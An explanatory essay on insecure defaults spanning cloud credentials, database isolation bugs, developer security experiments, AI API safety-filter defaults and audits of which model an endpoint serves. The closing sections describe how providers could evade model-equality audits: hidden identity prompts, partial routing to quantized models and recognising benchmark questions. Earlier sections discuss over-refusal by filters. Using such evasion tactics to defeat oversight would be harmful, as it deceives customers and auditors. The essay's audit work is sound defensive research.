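A program on a rented AWS server often needs credentials to use other AWS services, such as S3. Developers used to store a permanent key in the program's code or settings, where it could easily leak. AWS offered a safer alternative, the instance metadata service. The program requests temporary credentials from an address that works only from inside the server, so developers don't have to store or replace any keys.

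The original version answered any request that came from the server, without checking who had initiated it. Web programs often fetch addresses for their users, for example to preview a link. If an attacker can make such a program fetch the special address, the program may return the server's credentials. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. At Capital One, the intruder sent the request through a misconfigured firewall that had permission to read the bank's buckets.

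AWS released a second version of the metadata service in November 2019, four months after the breach became public (InstaTunnel, *Cloud Metadata Service Exploitation*, 2025). Under the new version, a program must request a token and then include it in the next request. Attackers usually control only the address that a program fetches, so they can't complete both steps. The new version also rejects token requests that contain a header added by many proxy servers (Datadog Security Labs, *Misconfiguration Spotlight*).

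But AWS kept the old version running alongside the new one, because switching it off would have broken programs that still used it. Owners had to disable it on each server. In September 2022, almost three years later, about 93% of servers still allowed the old version.

AWS then started to change the defaults. In late 2022 it let server images require the new version, and it turned this requirement on in its own Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024 it let customers require the new version for all future servers in a region. Later that year, Datadog found that 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks required it, compared with 10% of servers more than a year old. Across all servers, the share was 32%, and it rose to about half by 2025. The gap between new and old servers suggests that the defaults mattered, although owners who had heard about the problem may also have set up their new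 servers more carefully.

One of Datadog's results bears on why people leave a default alone. In 2024, 70% of servers had used only the new version in the previous two weeks. The 32% that required it are part of that group, so about 38% of all servers still accepted the old kind of request although nothing seemed to need it. Their owners could have switched it off without losing anything, but they might not have known that, and a wrong guess would have broken a working program. In the inspection model, the effort of finding this out is part of the effort of inspecting.

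Long-lived keys have since returned with AI services. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), Microsoft's Azure Foundry, which gives customers access to AI models, creates these keys by default, and 97% of the Azure organizations studied leave this setting unchanged. On Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock, only 17% of organizations use such keys. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the Azure figure includes organizations that may never use their keys, while the Bedrock figure counts only those that do. Still, someone who steals an Azure key can run up a bill or resell the access, even if its owner never used it.

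### Testing what a managed database guarantees

Customers can check whether a bucket is public, but they can't easily check whether a database keeps simultaneous transactions apart as well as its isolation level requires. Jepsen, a firm run by the engineer Kyle Kingsbury, specializes in testing this. Its software sends a database thousands of random transactions, records every result, and looks for sets of results that no permitted order of events could have produced.

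In April 2025 Jepsen reported that Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL, a managed database service, violated snapshot isolation when it ran as a "multi-AZ cluster". Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads from a consistent picture of the database at a single moment. In a multi-AZ cluster, a main server accepts all changes and copies them to replicas in other data centres, and the replicas can also answer queries.

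The error is called a long fork. Suppose that *x* and *y* are both 0. One writer sets *x* to 1 while another sets *y* to 1, and two readers look at about the same time:

| | Value of *x* | Value of *y* | Order this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader on the main server | 0 | 1 | *y* changed first |
| Reader on a replica | 1 | 0 | *x* changed first |

Snapshot isolation allows either reader's result alone but not both together, because all readers should see the two changes in the same order.

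Amazon explains the cause in *Understanding transaction visibility in PostgreSQL clusters with read replicas*. PostgreSQL finishes a transaction by recording it in a log, then removing it from a list of transactions in progress. Queries on the main server ignore changes made by any transaction still on that list. Suppose one transaction changes *x* and another changes *y*. If the *x* transaction enters the log first but the *y* transaction leaves the list first, readers on the main server briefly see only the new *y*. The replicas follow the log, so readers there see the new *x* first.

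Amazon replied that the behaviour comes from the community version of PostgreSQL, whose developers had discussed it since at least 2013. It said the problem causes no data loss or corruption and doesn't occur in single-zone deployments, which have no replicas for customers to read from. Even there, PostgreSQL can make changes visible in a different order from the log, but queries can't reveal the difference because the order is the same for every query on the single server.

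If that account is right, Amazon didn't introduce the flaw, and a company that ran its own PostgreSQL cluster would have it too. But a customer who moves from one server to a cluster, perhaps for reliability, can start getting results that a single server ruled out, even if the program stays the same. A stricter isolation level doesn't help, because the flaw affects every level.

Amazon also says that the flaw "rarely impacts application correctness in practice." In its harmless example, Alice sees a post reach first place on a news site, while Bob, reading from a replica, only ever sees it in second. Most programs probably tolerate this, but Amazon gives no measurements, and Jepsen's artificial transactions can't provide them. In the same post, Amazon calls a fix critical for some uses, such as sending queries to replicas, and warns that restoring a backup to a chosen point could produce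 a state that nobody could have seen on the main server, which would make an earlier error harder to trace.

Amazon's own default was more clearly at fault in an earlier test. In *MySQL 8.0.34*, Alvaro and Kingsbury (2023) ran RDS for MySQL clusters at the Serializable level. Even when every server was healthy, a reader could see one change but miss an earlier one that whoever made the later change had already seen. On a message board, a user could see a reply without the message it answers.

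Alvaro and Kingsbury suspected that the errors came from a setting that makes replicas apply transactions in their original order. MySQL has enabled it by default since version 8.0.27, but Amazon's configuration left it off, which lets replicas do more work in parallel. When Alvaro and Kingsbury turned the setting off on their own clusters, they got similar errors. Customers who choose Serializable accept slower transactions in return for correct results. Amazon's default removed part of that correctness, even though the isolation level was still shown as "Serializable". Alvaro and Kingsbury recommended that Amazon change the default or document its effect.

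Ordinary MySQL on a single server also had problems. At its default isolation level, Repeatable Read, a transaction that reads the same row twice should get the same value both times. In one test, 126 of 9,048 transactions read data that changed partway through. In another, a transaction read a person's name as "pebble", updated a different column, and then read the name as "moss". Transactions at this level could also overwrite each other's changes, much like the two withdrawals from one account. This makes it risky to use an object-relational mapper in the usual way, where a program loads an object, changes it and saves it.

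A developer who inspected MySQL's default could have missed the problem, although in the inspection model she always finds it. MySQL's manual and at least two books on MySQL stated that all ordinary reads in a transaction use the snapshot taken by the first one. The manual's only hint to the contrary was a sentence in a note on another page.

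## Experiments on whether developers change insecure defaults

Datadog found that new AWS servers were safer than old ones, but the new servers' owners may have been more careful. An experiment can rule out this explanation by randomly assigning each developer a tool or instruction. Most of these experiments involve encryption or passwords, where a program can work correctly and still be insecure.

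### Encryption libraries

*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 256 Python programmers recruited through the code-sharing site GitHub. Each programmer had to use one of five encryption libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. Some had to create an encryption key, store it safely and encrypt a message, while others had harder tasks involving pairs of public and private keys. The instructions said the program's users might have their devices confiscated and hacked, so every programmer had a reason to think about security.

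The most popular library, PyCrypto, leaves several decisions to the programmer, including the mode, which determines how to encrypt a message too long to encrypt in one piece. The default mode, ECB, encrypts identical pieces identically, so patterns in the message remain visible. Of the 41 people who did the easier tasks with PyCrypto, 23 encrypted their message with a weak mode. Some chose ECB explicitly and others kept the default. Acar and colleagues don't count the two groups separately, so at most 23 people kept the default.

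Three of the other libraries, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, handle these decisions automatically in the easier encryption task, so none of the 88 people who used them for it chose a weak method or mode.

Acar and colleagues measured the overall difference with odds ratios. The odds of a secure solution are the number of secure solutions divided by the number of insecure ones. Compared with PyCrypto, the odds were 24.5 times as high with Keyczar, 19.3 times with cryptography.io and 11.3 times with PyNaCl. If 20% of solutions with one library were secure, an odds ratio of 11.3 would mean 74% were secure with the other, and a ratio of 24.5 would mean 86%. These estimates are rough. The Keyczar figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 95, because few people got Keyczar to work at all, and one of them complained that the documentation was bad.

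The simpler libraries also left some problems for the programmer to solve. PyNaCl handled the encryption choices but had no function for turning a password into an encryption key, so 17 of its 29 users in the easier tasks invented their own insecure method.

Web searches also influenced developers' choices. Eleven PyCrypto users protected their stored key with DES, an obsolete method, and nine of them cited web pages that contained insecure examples. Another library, M2Crypto, also makes programmers choose a method, but none of its users chose a weak one, and the top search results for M2Crypto used a strong method. For a programmer who copies code, the first example in a search can work like a default, even though the library's makers didn't choose it.

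The libraries differed in documentation and features as well as defaults, so the odds ratios measure the effect of a whole library, not how much PyCrypto would improve if its makers changed only the default mode. In 78 of 396 working solutions, the programmer believed that insecure code was secure, and no library made this mistake significantly less common.

### Storing passwords

A website should never store its users' passwords as readable text, because anyone who steals the database can log in as any user. It should instead store a hash, a scrambled value that can't be converted back into the password. It should also add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing, and repeat the calculation many times to slow down anyone who tries to guess the passwords.

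In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) looked for popular web frameworks that store passwords this way by default and found none. In some frameworks, such as Spring, developers can call a function that handles the hashing, the salt and the repetition. In others, such as JavaServer Faces (JSF), they have to write this code themselves or add another library. In both cases, a developer who does nothing about security stores readable passwords.

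In one experiment, 20 computer science students had up to eight hours to build the registration page for a university social network. Half used the Spring framework and half used JSF. Within each group, half were told to store the passwords securely, and the others were told that the study was about how easy the frameworks were to use. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, including 18 of the original 20.

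None of the 20 students who weren't told to store passwords securely did so, although two tried and ten had Spring's function available. Of the 20 who were told, 14 tried and 12 succeeded.

Students may care less about security in a laboratory than at work. Of the 28 who stored passwords insecurely, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) checked this by posing as a start-up and hiring 43 freelancers to write similar code for a photo-sharing site. All used JSF. The researchers excluded one from the comparison because he had suspected the job was a study.

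In the table, a solution counts as hashed if it used any kind of hash, and as good practice if it scored at least 6 out of 7 on the researchers' scale. The freelancers' results are for the first version they submitted.

| Group | Told to store passwords securely? | People | Hashed | Good practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, JSF | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Students, Spring | No | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Students, JSF | Yes | 10 | 5 | 2 |
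| Students, Spring | Yes | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Freelancers, JSF | No | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| Freelancers, JSF | Yes | 21 | 13 | 5 |

When nobody mentioned security, freelancers who thought they were working for a real company did slightly better than the students, but most still stored readable passwords or disguised them in ways that are easy to undo. The students' excuse was therefore mostly wrong. The odds of hashing were 6.6 times as high for freelancers who were told to store passwords securely, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 37.

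Spring's function made no difference to students who weren't thinking about security. Among those who were, it seems to have helped a lot: all seven who hashed their passwords with Spring followed good practice, compared with two of the five who hashed theirs with JSF. The groups are too small to be sure, but the likely reason is that Spring's function adds a salt and repeats the calculation automatically. Among the first 20 students, all three who used it kept its default number of repetitions, which suggests that developers leave good defaults unchanged too.

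All 12 students with secure solutions had copied the security code from the web. Spring's good defaults may therefore have reached them through tutorials whose writers had already found the right function.

Freelancers were also less likely to accept the job at €100 when the description mentioned security. Only 11 of 31 accepted it, compared with 12 of 18 when security wasn't mentioned. One freelancer asked for another €20 to add security later. In the inspection model, extra pay for security is part of the cost of checking, and the freelancer would bear little of the loss from a stolen database. When the pay was doubled to €200, the share of secure first versions rose from 6 of 20 to 11 of 22. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a larger experiment might find an effect.

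### A warning inside the library

Library makers can't always replace an insecure default, because the change may break existing programs, but they can make the library print a warning. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 53 experienced programmers, using PyCrypto and some of the same tasks as the 2017 experiment. Half had the ordinary version, and the others had a version that printed a warning whenever their code used certain weak methods. The warning gave the line number, explained the risk, showed secure code to use instead and said how to turn the warning off.

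Programmers fixed 8 of the 11 solutions that triggered a warning. In the ordinary version, 22 solutions would have triggered one, and only 1 of those ended up secure. The odds ratio is 56, though it is based on only 33 solutions. This result supports the inspection model, which would have been hard to defend if programmers had kept an insecure setting despite a warning and a ready-made fix.

Overall, 50.7% of solutions were secure with the warnings and 26.9% without them. This comparison is less reliable because about 78% of those who started with the warning version dropped out, compared with 55% of those who started with the ordinary one, so the people who finished may have differed between the two groups. Only five of the dropouts had seen a warning, so the warnings probably didn't cause many people to quit.

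The warnings also covered only 24 of the 44 solutions that ended up insecure across both groups. For example, four people used public-key encryption where the researchers hadn't expected it, and the library had no warning for that. A programmer who knows that a library prints warnings might wrongly assume that code without a warning is safe, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Are programmers like consumers?

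Defaults affect many other decisions, such as whether people save for retirement or register as organ donors. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies totaling 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose it from 50% to 77%. The effect varied widely between studies. It tended to be larger for consumer purchases and when people took the default as a recommendation, and smaller for environmental choices.

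The effects on programmers look even bigger, but the experiments changed different things. Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the same choice with different defaults. The password experiments changed the instructions, and the encryption experiment changed the whole library. The closest match would be an experiment that changed only a single default in one library, but none of the programmer experiments did this.

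Defaults plausibly affect programmers more strongly than they affect pension savers. A person filling in a pension form can see that there is a choice, while a programmer who calls an encryption function may not know that modes exist. The programmer may also assume that experts chose the default, and so treat it as a recommendation. And much of the harm from a programmer's bad choice falls on other people, whereas someone who saves too little for retirement bears the harm personally.

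But programmers, unlike most consumers, may also have to change a default to make their program work. For example, anyone who kept a MongoDB database on a separate machine had to change its safer default. A safe default that gets in the way of an ordinary task will probably not last as long as a pension plan's default, so the average from consumer research is a poor guide to how many programmers will keep a particular setting.

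### When a language model writes the code

Many developers now describe a program and let a language model write it, so the model makes these choices. In *When AI Takes the Wheel*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Chrome extensions, small programs that add features to the browser. They wrote 140 descriptions based on real extensions with known vulnerabilities and asked each model to build every extension 12 times.

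To limit the damage from a malicious website, Chrome gives code that runs inside web pages few privileges, while a separate background script can read cookies, browsing history and other private data. The two communicate by sending messages. This separation protects the user only if the background script restricts which messages it acts on.

In one scenario, GPT-4o wrote a Chrome extension to manage logins to the US patent office's website. Its background script listened for messages from outside the extension and sent the login cookie to any sender that requested it, without checking the sender's identity. Chrome lets other extensions send such messages by default, but web pages need permission in the extension's settings file.

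Depending on the model, 18% to 50% of the scenarios produced at least one vulnerable extension in 12 attempts. Across all 1,680 attempts per model, about 6% to 16% of the extensions were vulnerable. The second range is closer to the risk for a developer who generates one extension and uses it.

Even that range may be too high for ordinary requests, because every description came from an extension already known to be vulnerable. The researchers also gave the models the original extension's essential permissions, so the models didn't generate every setting. The detection software does seem to have been accurate. The researchers checked 200 of its results by hand and found no false alarms and two missed vulnerabilities. They didn't test whether anyone could exploit the flaws or whether the extensions worked.

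Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, sometimes did worse, but the evidence is mixed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 produced the largest number of vulnerable extensions (277), but another, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, produced the smallest (108). All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so the rates are out of date.

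The effect of the instructions may be more lasting. Every request included an instruction to make sure that the extension worked "correctly and securely", but the models still wrote vulnerable code. When the researchers listed specific requirements, such as checking where messages came from, GPT-4o rewrote the patent office extension to accept messages only from its own parts. This is a single example, but it fits Kalumin and Deshpande's results with two newer models, which added checks to their SQL only when the prompt listed the rules.

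The students and freelancers received an instruction somewhere between these two. It told them what to protect but not how to store passwords. A developer who knows enough to give a model that instruction has already noticed the problem, which most of the students did not do.

### Time, teams and review

Random assignment lets these experiments measure well how a tool or an instruction affects someone using it for the first time. But real projects last for months, and other people usually look at the code. A warning may also become less effective with repetition, as with the testers who stopped fewer dangerous commands the more approval prompts they had seen. Gorski and colleagues planned a field experiment to study this.

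In both encryption experiments, fewer than 1% of the programmers who received an email finished the study, and those who did were more active on GitHub than average. They were probably more interested in their code than most programmers, so other programmers probably make the same mistakes at least as often.

The freelancer experiment included a simple form of review. When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who received this request, 12 added hashing. One called it "a piece of cake" and finished in 10 minutes, using an outdated hash with no salt. Only 4 of the 18 met good practice in the end.

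The researchers reviewed the code as a client with no security knowledge might, and accepted anything that looked scrambled. Eight other freelancers submitted insecure first versions that passed this check. Three encrypted the passwords with a key that could also decrypt them. The other five used Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as text, which anyone can reverse in seconds.

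## Default safety filters in AI APIs and tests of what an endpoint serves

None of the 20 students who heard nothing about security stored passwords safely. Developers who call an AI API are often in a similar position. If they never think about safety filters, they get the provider's defaults, which differ widely among five large providers.

### What five providers filter by default

In July 2024, the API for Google's Gemini models checked prompts and answers for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. By default, Google blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. By October 2026, Google's *Safety settings* listed these filters as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, citing "the model's inherent safety". Google still blocks a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, and developers can't turn those protections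 off.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, filters much more. As of June 2026, it set a medium severity threshold for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in both prompts and answers. It also checked prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and answers for protected text and code. Developers can change these settings.

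Amazon sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service, and it calls the service's filters guardrails. According to the AWS reference page *guardrailIdentifier*, Bedrock applies no guardrail to a request unless the request specifies one. A company's administrator can override this by imposing a guardrail on every request, as *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* describes. AWS also runs its own checks. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may block apparent child abuse images, and it keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some customers are temporarily exempt.

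OpenAI pays more attention to patterns of use. Since GPT-5, it has sorted requests by risk, and it may restrict users whose biology or chemistry requests look suspicious. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If it continues, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar limits on the models the company considers most capable of hacking. OpenAI also offers a free Moderation API, which its *Safety best practices* recommends, but developers have to add it themselves.

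Developers can send OpenAI a code, called a safety identifier, for each of their users. The code is optional, but without it, OpenAI can cut off the whole organization's access over one user's suspicious requests. Developers therefore bear some of the loss from misuse, which in the inspection model gives them a reason to check their settings.

Anthropic's classifiers are always on, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Developers can't adjust them, but they can decide what happens after a refusal.

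The providers also differ in how they report blocks. Every reply from a web service carries a status code, such as 200 for success or 400 for a rejected request.

| Service | What a developer gets by setting nothing | How a block reaches the program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Core protections only, for Gemini 2.5 and later | A 400 error |
| Azure OpenAI | Four filters at medium severity, plus checks for jailbreaks and protected material | A 400 error, or a field in the response |
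| Amazon Bedrock | No guardrail, but some abuse detection | With a guardrail, a preset message in place of the answer |
| OpenAI API | Checks for dangerous biology and chemistry, and for hacking on some models | An error, a delayed or missing answer, or lost access |
| Anthropic API | Classifiers that stay on, and no fallback model | A 200 response with a field that marks the refusal |

### Changing only the model or the host

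Suppose a studio uses a model to write dialogue for a war game and leaves the safety filters at their defaults. In July 2024 its program calls `gemini-1.5-flash`, so Google blocks any line with a medium or high probability of being dangerous. Later the studio switches to `gemini-2.5-flash` and changes nothing else, which turns all four filters off. The studio will probably notice that fewer lines are blocked. If the new model sometimes writes abuse that the old filter would have caught, the studio may not find out until a player complains.

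The filters also depend on which company hosts the model. If the studio moves from OpenAI's own API to the same OpenAI model on Azure, it gets Microsoft's four filters. Microsoft rates fictional violence as low severity if the text doesn't glorify it, so ordinary battle scenes should pass. But it rates graphic descriptions of death as medium, so some of the game's darker scenes could now fail.

Changing hosts can also remove a feature that a program relies on. In June 2026, Anthropic's own API could automatically retry refused requests on another model, but this feature was unavailable to customers who used the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry.

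Providers know that choosing a model partly means choosing a safety setting. In 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try the older Sonnet 4.

### Probability and severity

Two filters set to "medium" may measure different things. The Gemini API blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, while Microsoft's thresholds are based on how severe it is. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, although the second describes a worse injury. A probability filter could therefore block the first sentence and allow the second.

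Google uses a different rule for the same models on Google Cloud. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the API there scores both probability and severity by default, and blocks an answer if either score reaches the threshold. In one of its examples, an answer is rated "negligible" for probability of being hate speech (0.11) and "low" for severity (0.28). With the threshold at "low and above", Google Cloud's hate speech filter would block that answer because of its severity, while the ordinary Gemini API's filter would pass it. A developer who copies the threshold from one service to the other can therefore get a stricter or looser filter without meaning to.

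The documentation doesn't always make the default clear. In July 2026, the same Google Cloud page listed "off" as the default from `gemini-2.5-flash` onwards, but its instructions for sending requests without Google's software library used `gemini-2.5-flash` as their example and marked medium as the default. A careful developer could come away with the wrong answer, just as readers of MySQL's manual could.

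### Moving the constraint into the model

Google's explanation implies that its newer models need less filtering because their training already prevents most harmful answers. If the models refuse the right requests on their own, developers don't need a crude filter that also blocks harmless text, and that part of the old tradeoff is gone. Google's settings guide includes no figures to support this, so developers can't use it to tell how many of the answers the old filter blocked would now get through.

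The rest of the decision has moved from the filter to the model's training, where a developer can see less of it. A filter has a threshold that she can adjust, and it reports when it blocks something, but a model usually declines a request in ordinary prose. Anthropic's API, for example, marks a classifier's refusal with a field but returns the model's own refusals as standard text. To count those, a developer has to search the answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that" or have another model read them.

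Gemini has two safety settings that block nothing. The default, `OFF`, hides a little more than necessary because it returns no safety ratings. The other, `BLOCK_NONE`, returns Google's ratings of each answer, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* recommends it for developers who have their own moderation. A developer could use the ratings to see that, say, 2% of her application's answers scored high for harassment, and then decide whether to filter them. On Google Cloud, `BLOCK_NONE` isn't available to every customer.

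Partial answers are even harder to detect than refusals. If a model leaves out a dangerous step, the answer may look complete, and no field in the API response marks the omission. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions", which give as much help as is safe instead of simply complying or refusing. In OpenAI's own tests, this made the model both safer and more helpful than training it to refuse. Although the tests weren't independent, they are good evidence that better training can ease the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

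A developer can still learn a lot by keeping a set of realistic prompts and rerunning them whenever she changes models. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* suggests measuring how often the model completes the task, which subjects it refuses, and whether small changes in wording affect the result.

She may also need to repeat the tests even if she has changed nothing. AWS updates the models behind its guardrails, and its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* advises customers to keep testing. A single update protects every customer, but it may also make an application refuse requests it used to accept. Google, by contrast, doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released.

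So this constraint has mostly moved from an adjustable filter to decisions made by the people who train the model, and developers who don't run their own tests can't see it.

### The providers' reasons

The best argument for weaker default filters is that strict ones block legitimate work. AWS mentions police analysts who read threats, health workers who process notes about patients in crisis, and moderators who review abusive posts. The same alarming words appear in all of these texts, and a filter can't detect why someone sent them. Microsoft's definition of medium-severity violence includes historical references to genocide that don't endorse it, so the default filter could block text in a history teacher's application. Microsoft also trained and tested its main text filters in only eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others.

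Such blocks can puzzle developers. In August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release, a developer asked on OpenAI's forum why simple prompts failed only on that model (*Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*). The developer had received an error message saying that the prompt was invalid and advising a different one. We can't tell from one complaint how often this happened, but such errors are a reason a provider might prefer to leave optional filters off.

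Anthropic, by contrast, argues in favour of strict filters. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) acknowledge that harmless technical work sometimes triggers that model's filters, but say that blocking biology and cybersecurity so broadly let Anthropic release the model's other abilities sooner. On this view, biologists and security researchers get a weaker model for a while so that everyone else doesn't have to wait. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, but the guide gives no rate of mistaken blocks, so these researchers can't judge how much they are giving up.

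As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests that its classifiers refused before the model wrote anything, though in June it had charged for none. It charged in three categories where it measured few false alarms: biology, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It didn't charge for cybersecurity or general harms, which suggests that false alarms are more common there. By waiving those charges, Anthropic bears a small part of the cost of its errors.

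### A refusal that looks like a success

Programmers usually write separate code for requests that fail. This Python program saves the model's answer and shows an error page if something goes wrong:

```
try:
    response = client.messages.create(
        model="claude-fable-5",
        max_tokens=1024,
        messages=messages)
    text = "".join(block.text for block in response.content
                   if block.type == "text")
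    save_answer(text)
except anthropic.APIError:
    show_error_page()
```

Suppose a classifier refuses the request before the model writes anything. Anthropic's API returns status 200, a `stop_reason` of "refusal" and an empty list of content. Python sees no error, so it joins nothing together and saves an empty answer. If the classifier steps in halfway through, the program may save half an answer, which Anthropic says developers should discard. Two extra lines would catch both cases, provided that the program checks them before saving anything:

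```
if response.stop_reason == "refusal":
    handle_refusal(response)
```

The same problem occurs with batches, in which a developer submits many requests together and collects the results later. Anthropic labels a refused request "succeeded" because the API processed it.

This makes some sense, since a refusal isn't a malfunction and the response can carry details such as the category of the refusal. Google has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 it reported blocks in fields of an ordinary response, but its newer API returns a 400 error with a code that gives the reason. The newer method is safer for developers who check only for errors, but a program may treat the block like any other bad request unless it reads the code.

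Developers who want a fallback model have to ask for it in every request. Bricken and colleagues warn that the fallback can't be turned on for a whole account, and that separate code, such as a "try again" button or a second agent, can silently omit the setting. In June 2026 developers also had to name the model. With the later "default" option, Anthropic picks the model based on the refusal category, but it doesn't publish which model it picks for each category. For some categories it recommends no fallback, and the refusal stands.

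The handoff to the fallback model leaves a marker in the response, but counting markers can undercount the fallback model's answers. After a fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to it. Those responses carry no marker, because no classifier refused anything. Suppose a classifier refuses the third message in a ten-message conversation, and the weaker fallback model answers that message and the seven after it. A program that looks for the marker will find only one of those eight answers. The usage record lists every model that ran, so it gives the right number.

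### Testing which model an endpoint serves

Anthropic names the model that answered each request, but customers of any provider have to trust that the name is correct. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. The provider could save money by running a smaller model there instead, or a quantized one, whose numbers are rounded to use less memory. Customers see only text, and even an endpoint running the advertised model can give different answers to the same prompt, so comparing two answers doesn't show whether the model was switched.

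Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to a prompt, she counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). She then calculates a distance:

distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

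For example, suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If an answer from the trusted copy and one from the endpoint also match at 12 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6.

Chance alone can produce a small distance, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, she concludes that the endpoint is serving something different.

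Gao and colleagues first tested the method on models they had altered themselves, either by quantizing them or by watermarking their text with a hidden statistical pattern. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected the altered models a median of 77.4% of the time across these changes. It was much worse at detecting mild rounding from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, so they accepted either version as genuine in their audit.

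That audit covered 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models (the numbers that define them), so the researchers could run trusted copies. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Each test cost less than a dollar.

A failed test shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the original model's, but not why. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. But the answers from Perplexity's version were also unusually similar to one another, so Perplexity may have been running the right model with different settings. The distance only moderately predicted how much accuracy on coding problems changed. At the time, two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could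 alter a model's answers.

Every endpoint from Together AI, Azure, Deepinfra and Anyscale passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say that the company didn't see the results before publication.

### Providers that try to pass the test

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined several ways a company could cheat, a possibility Gao and colleagues didn't test.

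If a test asks a model for its name, the provider can defeat it by adding a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". Software that recognizes a model's style works better, and in earlier research it told different models apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used it to tell quantized models from the originals, its accuracy was around 50%, no better than chance.

The equality test also fails if a provider sends only one request in five to a quantized model and the rest to the real one. It then flags the provider about 5% of the time, which is also how often it wrongly flags an honest provider. Cai and colleagues found that on smaller models the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time even when every request went to the quantized model. Gao and colleagues reported a far higher median detection rate, so the test's reliability seems to depend heavily on the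 model and the set-up.

Standard benchmarks don't help much either in checking which model an endpoint serves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% on a broad test of knowledge, and its quantized version scored 77.84%. A difference this small may not matter to many customers, but these benchmarks covered knowledge, science and mathematics, so they can't show whether the quantized model refuses the same requests. A provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

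*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes an audit harder for a provider to recognize by using ordinary questions and sending each one to the endpoint only once. The auditor gets several answers to the same question from a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the endpoint's answer, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so something differs if the endpoint's answers consistently rank near the top or bottom. The auditor still needs a trusted copy, which customers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't have.

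They can compare endpoints with one another instead. *KBF* (2026) records a model's behaviour at the limits of its knowledge as a fingerprint, and later checks other endpoints against it. It tested 16 commercial endpoints from eight families of models, priced from $0.05 to $5.00 per million input tokens. A dishonest reseller who charged for the most expensive model and supplied the cheapest would save 99% of the input cost. *KBF* took its reference fingerprints through OpenRouter, a marketplace that can switch between providers automatically, so it had to choose one provider and turn the switching off. This method can show that a reseller's model differs from the official one, but not that the official one is what its maker claims.

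Resellers may be the bigger problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of the services. At one service, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing such a test doesn't prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

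Audits would be stronger if providers returned more information. Some return the probability the model gave each token, which Cai and colleagues consider the best evidence available from software. But in March 2025, 4 of the 11 providers they surveyed returned no probabilities, and even with them, an auditor needs the original model for comparison.

Special hardware could offer better proof, since some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and confirm to customers which model is inside. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small model, this reduced text output per second by about 15% for a single request, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. Providers would have to adopt the hardware, and customers would have to trust the chip's maker.

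### Testing the filter itself

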